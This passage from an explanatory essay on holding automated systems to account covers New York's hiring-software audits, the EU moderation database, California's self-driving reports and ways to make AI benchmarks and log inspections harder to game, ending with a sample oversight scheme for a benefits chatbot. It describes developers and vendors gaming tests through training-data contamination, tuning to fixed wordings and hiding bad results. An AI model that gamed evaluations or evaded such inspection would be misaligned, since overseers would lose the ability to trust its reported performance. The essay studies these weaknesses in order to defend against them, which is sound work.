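Openness helped to expose the problem with income and neighbourhood. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued in a published article that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. The service judged that there was no discrimination and took no steps to prevent or measure it, and van Dijck had no power to make it change. After the inspectors privately warned the service's boards in July 2025, the boards began to correct the software and prepare the privacy assessments that the law had required all along. The service had stopped using the tools by the time the report came out, according to DutchNews.nl.

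Registration might have helped earlier if filling in the form had led someone to notice the missing assessments. But very few of the algorithms already in the register had a fundamental rights assessment, so organisations can register a system without one. A stricter register could require evidence of tests on the live software, which would have caught the swapped formulas.

### New York's audits of hiring software

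New York City requires private employers, as well as city agencies, to publish a test result. Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers *automated employment decision tools*, such as programs that score job applications. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool until an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The employer must have the audit repeated every year and post a summary on its website.

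The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to the next stage. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. American regulators have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule. If the tool had passed one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below that threshold. A ratio below 0.80 may prompt an investigation but doesn't prove discrimination.

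Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.50, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city was relying on embarrassment, the threat of lawsuits and the choices of job seekers to push employers towards fairer tools.

The choice of data can change the ratio a good deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law lets an audit exclude data from certain periods, provided that the employer discloses this. In an invented example:

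| Period | Women passed | Men passed | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| July to December | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Whole year | 75 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.75 |

An employer could report 0.90 by leaving out the first six months. That would be reasonable if the vendor had replaced the tool in July, but misleading if nothing had changed. The law also lets auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

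### What an employer's silence means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere had 155 students act as job seekers a few months after the law took effect. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

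The researchers explain that nobody can know whether 95% of employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers rent the same program, the law may therefore apply to only one of them. It would cover an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 30%, but not one that gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30%. An applicant sees the same online form in both cases.

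The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law. They list seven possible reasons for silence, which on a plain reading of the rules range from innocent to unlawful:

| Why searchers might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
| --- | --- |
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
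| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but fears the consequences of posting it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

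Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If it covered only the 18 that posted audits, compliance was 100%, but if it covered 180, compliance was 10%. Some of the 18 may not have been covered, because an employer may publish out of caution. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

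The study has two limits, though neither removes the underlying problem. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so retailers and restaurants may behave differently. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The audits that did appear looked good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, which is about 2%, although the paper elsewhere implies 4%. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow for groups under 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

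People who work in the audit industry told the researchers' colleagues that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Their account contradicts one possible explanation, that the tools are fair. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The researchers found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

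Employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing one. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit would give the other side its first piece of evidence. Because the law requires publication but sets no minimum ratio and doesn't protect employers who disclose a poor one, employers who comply may run a greater risk than those who don't. An average of the published ratios would then reflect mostly good results.

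The law has changed some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. The researchers think this is the law's most promising effect, because it makes employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. But nobody has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters, so applicants to that employer may now face more bias.

### Enforcement by complaint

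The department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law relied mainly on complaints, and the state Comptroller tested how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

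The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some over the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published something, so the department's review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

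In December 2025 the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The department fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and accepted another in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, monitor the yearly deadline for audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found.

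The department said in its defense that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to do more. Its helpline was unlikely to bring in such evidence, because it misdirected most of the test callers. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it can do so and rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask a sample of the employers that have disclosed nothing how they use their software. It could then estimate how many employers the law covers, which is the number needed to calculate a compliance rate.

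The department has become more forceful since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written for companies in November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm tells clients to list their automated hiring tools. Employers that do this because they expect an investigation may be responding more to the commissioner than to the duty to publish.

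### Explaining each moderation decision

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids one weakness of these schemes by sending each explanation to someone who already has a reason to read it. When a service that hosts users' content removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the affected user a *statement of reasons*. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions need to contain, calls this the most developed record of its kind. In an invented case, software removes a tenant's post about her landlord, and the statement might read:

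| What the statement must cover | Sample content |
| --- | --- |
| Restriction | Post removed |
| Territory and duration, where relevant | Whole EU, permanent |
| Facts and circumstances | The post contained a private address |
| Use of automation | Software detected and removed the post |
| Legal or contractual ground | Platform's rule against sharing personal information |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Internal complaint, outside dispute body or court |

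Online platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) describes it as an open, standardised repository for all of these statements. It is the largest public log of platforms' moderation decisions, many of which are fully automated.

*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of the database, found some gains in transparency but considered platforms' compliance problematic because the database's structure leaves them a lot of discretion over what they report. *Record Sufficiency* cites three empirical studies that found large differences between platforms in what they submit.

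Such differences are hard to interpret because each platform, like New York's employers, decides how to classify its own conduct. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 advertisements for the same scam, but one files them under fraud and the other under a general breach of its terms. A researcher who searches for fraud will find 1,000 removals on the first platform and none on the second. The database does at least contain an entry that researchers can question, whereas the city's law lets an employer leave no record at all.

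Researchers can also compare the database with the transparency reports that the largest platforms must publish. If a platform reports 1.2 million removals over a period and the database holds 900,000, one source may be incomplete, or the platform may count a single decision about several posts differently in each. Close agreement would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that either is accurate, because the same company writes both. The only copies of the statements outside the company's control are those sent to users. If enough users shared theirs, researchers could look for matching entries in the database, though its lack of personal data would make this laborious.

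Even when an entry is accurate, readers of the database usually can't tell whether the platform was right to remove the post, because they can't see what it contained. The tenant knows what she posted and whether the address was private, and the statement she receives has to explain how to challenge the removal. If she wins, the platform has been held accountable for that one decision, even if nobody ever opens the database.

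The EU AI Act gives people a similar right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems affect them. If the agent that closed the man's benefits claim counts as high-risk, he could ask the office what part the agent played and what the main elements of the decision were.

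## Choosing metrics and checks that are harder to game

The right to an explanation helps the man whose claim the agent closed, but a council deciding whether to keep the agent needs to know how it treats everyone. The council needs a published figure for this, but publishing one gives the office and its vendor a reason to improve the figure instead of the service. Choosing measures and checks carefully can limit this problem, although every method requires money, time or some loss of openness.

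### Disengagements and crashes

An *activity measure* counts what an organisation or its system does, while an *outcome measure* counts what happens to people as a result. Self-driving cars are a good case for comparing them because both kinds of figure exist.

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report *disengagements*, in which the car stops driving itself. The old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered technology failures and cases where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required a takeover. Critics objected that this let companies decide what counted. For example, companies might differ on whether to report a takeover when a test driver brakes for a cyclist the car may already have detected. A company could also report fewer disengagements by testing on quiet roads, or by telling drivers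 to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous.

People used the reports to judge companies anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised Nuro because its average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's cars may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

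The reports also left out commercial services and systems that a driver must supervise constantly (those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale). Goytia (2026), in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, reports that Tesla recorded no test miles in California for the sixth year running, although many Californians drive with its driver-assistance software.

The DMV has now dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts it. Their replacements appear in rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. Four of the new or expanded measures are:

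| What the DMV receives | What decides whether an event counts | How a company might still game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures that make a test driver take over | The company's judgement, but it can't omit a failure because a simulation predicted no harm | Call a failure a precaution |
| Hard braking during tests, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | A fixed threshold for how sharply the car slows | Tune the car to brake just below the threshold |
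| Notices of traffic violations | A police officer's judgement | Fail to forward a notice that an officer left in the car |
| Crashes | Federal reporting rules | Drive on easier roads |

The old criticism still applies to the first row. The braking threshold leaves less room for judgement, but a car tuned to stay below it might hit something it could have avoided by braking harder. Police notices are harder to game because people outside the company write them.

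The California DMV rules also require a company that had no system failures in a month to report that. New York's law on hiring software has no such requirement, which is one reason an employer's silence is hard to interpret. California's monthly reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect, so it began in late August if they took effect the day they were approved.

The usual outcome measure is injury crashes per mile. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas without a human driver. The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo, with the injury figures as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the first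 two.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes fewer | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,026 | About 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |

Crash figures are harder to game than disengagement figures. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it can't lower the total by blaming the other driver. Waymo (2025) also lists each crash with its federal report number, so outsiders can check the list against the government's data. An injured person or another driver may report a crash independently.

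The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group funded by insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo. Its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles and counted all reported crashes, not only those with injuries, so the 68% figure doesn't contradict the 82% one. The overall figure may hide differences between cities, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

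An outcome measure still depends on a fair comparison. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the figures can't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Changes to the federal reporting rules, such as those of June 2025, can also alter the number of reported crashes without any change in safety.

The main drawback of outcome measures is that it takes a long time to collect enough data. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, a company's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before anyone could be 95% confident that they were safer than human drivers. All the companies with Californian testing permits together drove a little over 9 million miles in the latest reporting year. Regulators therefore still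 need activity measures, despite their faults, when they have to decide about a new company.

Unlike someone in a crash, a claimant who gets bad advice from a benefits office may never know that anything went wrong, so the office can't rely on complaints to measure outcomes. Somebody has to read the conversations and look for people who lost money.

### Keeping the questions secret

Until enough outcomes are known, buyers have to rely on tests, and a public test can stop working once its answers get into training data. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this ended the use of SWE-bench Verified, which had been the standard coding test for 18 months. In February 2026 it emerged that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions word for word.

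Keeping a test's topic secret can also make a developer spread its effort more evenly. Suppose the chatbot's vendor has ten weeks to improve answers on appeals and part-time work, and each week spent on a topic raises the score for that topic by one point. If the vendor knows that the test will cover only appeals, it will spend all ten weeks on them. But if the tester will choose the topic by tossing a coin, ten weeks on appeals brings either ten points or none, while five weeks on each topic guarantees five. Both plans average five points, so a vendor that dislikes risk will split its time.

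Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a more general version in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. Keeping the exact reward rule secret leads the worker to balance effort more evenly, but it also exposes the worker to more risk, and the employer may have to pay more to compensate. Secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and the worker is strongly averse to risk. If a week on appeals added three points instead of one, the vendor might well ignore part-time work and accept the risk.

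Keeping the test's contents secret therefore reduces the problem described by the multitask model, that rewards for measured work draw effort away from everything else, but only for topics that might appear on the test. If a vendor knows the test never covers privacy, the test still gives it no reason to work on privacy.

A hidden test is also harder for outsiders to check, and even careful testers write faulty questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. The researchers wrote groups of closely related questions and had people try one question from each group. Of the 251 groups that passed this check, they later threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key or similar faults. If they had skipped that review and kept every question secret, developers would have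 had little chance of noticing the faults.

The testers compromised by publishing 112 of the final 544 questions and keeping 432 private. Models' rankings on the public questions closely match those on the whole test, with a correlation of 0.97, although this is partly because the whole test includes the public questions. Outsiders can check the public questions for mistakes. If a developer trains a model on them, the model should do unusually well on those questions and worse on the private ones, which would alert the testers.

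But the testers work for Google, whose models compete on the test. They don't seem to have favoured Google's models, since OpenAI's took the top two places. Even so, an independent body would be better placed to hold the private questions. The questions could still leak, because testing a model through its developer's service means sending them to that developer, which could keep a copy.

Another approach is to keep changing the test. Zhang and colleagues rate AI code-review tools by whether programmers act on the tools' suggestions, and they collect new cases from public projects every day. A developer can't memorise cases that haven't been collected yet, and faking the results would require changing the behaviour of many programmers.

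A tool might still score well by making suggestions that are easy to act on but not very useful. To test for this, the researchers had experts judge 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded. Across 11 tools, the experts' judgements had a correlation of 0.69 with the automatic scores, which is encouraging but leaves room for error. The researchers excluded more than half of the code changes because they showed no human activity after the tool's review, so it was impossible to tell whether the programmer had rejected the advice or never read it.

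A tester can keep questions secret during a test and still let others check them later by publishing a hash of the questions beforehand and the questions themselves after retiring them. Anyone can then look for mistakes in the questions and confirm that the tester didn't swap them. However, somebody has to keep writing new questions, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare.

### Averages and minimum standards

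Even a secret test can reward a vendor for neglecting something important if the tester publishes only an average. In this invented example, two chatbots answer questions on four topics:

| Topic | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic eligibility | 98% | 86% |
| How to apply | 97% | 87% |
| Appeals | 96% | 85% |
| Part-time work | 61% | 84% |
| Average | 88% | 85.5% |
| Passes a minimum of 80% in every topic | No | Yes |

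Chatbot A has the best average score, although it gives part-time workers a wrong answer about two times in five. When vendors are judged on the average, A's vendor gains as much from an extra point on basic eligibility as on part-time work, so it will choose whichever costs less to improve. With a minimum standard for each topic, the vendor can't pass without fixing the part-time answers.

Requiring a minimum score in each topic calls for longer tests, because each topic adds a chance to fail through bad luck. Suppose a chatbot's long-run accuracy is 84% in each of the four topics. With 50 questions per topic, it has about a 52% chance of scoring below 80% in at least one topic. With 500 per topic, the chance is about 3%.

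Setting the minimum also takes judgement, and a vendor that passes has no reason to improve further. If the minimum is too high, nobody passes and buyers learn little about which system is better. For example, all nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index would have failed a rule requiring a C in every domain, including Anthropic, whose overall C+ included a D+ for existential safety. Publishing the score for each topic alongside the pass or fail result avoids much of this problem.

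### Getting the answer right every time

A score can also fail to show how often a system contradicts itself. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The questions came in groups of four versions, which differed in details such as names or layout. From the six tries, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four versions four times.

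| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. That average would have been about 60% if their mistakes had been random, but it was higher because mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

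Consistency scoring makes it harder for a developer to benefit from one lucky run or from tuning a model to one exact wording. It also separates models that look almost equal on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 is about seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 behind in the second. The extra work is modest where a program can mark the answers, though Kelly and colleagues still needed 3,264 answers per model instead of 544.

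The researchers chose questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so the 86% isn't an everyday success rate. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and a text chatbot may never have to read one. On text questions alone, the top nine models got all 16 answers right between 83% and 97% of the time.

### What 600 random entries can reveal

Nobody can read every entry in a large log, but a random sample can reveal a good deal. If 0.5% of entries record violations, each randomly chosen entry has a 99.5% chance of being innocent. The chance that 600 entries include at least one violation is:

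1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Rarer violations need larger samples:

| Share of entries that are violations | 100 entries | 600 entries | 3,000 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, an inspector needs a random sample of about three divided by the violation rate, or 600 entries if one in 200 is a violation. The size of the log hardly matters, so 600 entries work about as well for ten million conversations as for a hundred thousand. Random inspection therefore takes little work even for large systems, and staff can't prepare for it by tidying up a few entries, because they don't know which ones the inspector will pick.

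The inspector has to draw the sample after the office has given a hash of the log to an outside party. Otherwise the office could rewrite the selected entries before the inspector reads them. A sample of 600 entries is better for detecting a problem than for measuring how common it is. If 0.5% of entries are violations, the inspector should expect to find about three, but might easily find one or six.

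The calculation assumes that the log contains every violation and that the reviewer recognises each one. If a reviewer recognised only 37% of violations, the share of altered records that people flagged in Dai and colleagues' experiment, the chance of finding at least one in 600 entries would be:

| What the log contains | Reviewer recognises all violations | Reviewer recognises 37% |
| --- | --- | --- |
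| All violations | 95% | 67% |
| Half of the violations | 78% | 43% |
| No violations | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors can't find an unlogged violation by sampling the log, however large the sample, so they also need a second record, such as the vendor's own copy of each exchange.

False alarms also take time, because someone has to check each one. At the 10% rate in the same experiment, a reviewer of 600 entries would raise about 60 false alarms and find about one real violation.

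Experts also miss faults in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues had the same 50 code changes independently reviewed several times, and each new review found real problems that the previous one had missed. An inspector can estimate how much a reviewer misses by secretly adding known violations to the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds. This takes little effort, but the planted violations have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

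### A specification for the benefits chatbot

The benefits office could combine these methods as follows. The pass mark and sample size are examples, and a larger office might want a bigger sample.

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| What to log | Every question and answer, with the time, model version and prompt template; every change to the instructions, with the name of the person who approved it. The vendor keeps a second copy of each exchange. |
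| What to publish every three months | The number of people wrongly told they can't claim, out of the conversations checked; the test score for each topic, with the model version and template tested; every change to the instructions. The office reports even when it has found no errors. |
| What to keep hidden | Test questions until their retirement, with a hash published in advance; claimants' conversations; staff names, except from the ombudsman. |
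| Who checks | The city ombudsman, with caseworkers from another office. They run the hidden test and read 600 conversations, which they choose at random after the office has lodged the log's latest hash. They also compare the log with the vendor's copy. |
| What counts as a pass | In every topic, the chatbot gets at least 80% of the questions right. A question counts as right only if the chatbot answers four wordings of it correctly, four times each. |
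| What follows a failure | The chatbot stops answering questions on that topic and refers people to a caseworker. The office contacts everyone it can identify who got wrong advice and pays what it owes them. The topic returns only after the chatbot passes a new hidden test. |
| What follows concealment | The ombudsman reports to the council, which can withhold the vendor's fee or close the chatbot. |

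The rules for failure are modeled on California's, where the DMV can now restrict where and when a company operates its cars, or how many it operates, without banning the company. A regulator whose only penalty is a ban may hesitate to use it for a moderate fault. The office could also publish a redacted version of its records with a reason for each redaction, as California does.

Reading 600 conversations at five minutes each would take a caseworker about 50 hours every three months. Writing new test questions would probably take longer. The ombudsman could base some questions on real conversations, with personal details removed, so that the chatbot is less likely to detect the test. The office would also have to tell users that a caseworker may read what they type.

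If the office had run a test like this before launch, its original chatbot would almost certainly have failed on part-time work, since it got most of the consultant's questions on that topic wrong. It would then have referred the woman to a caseworker.
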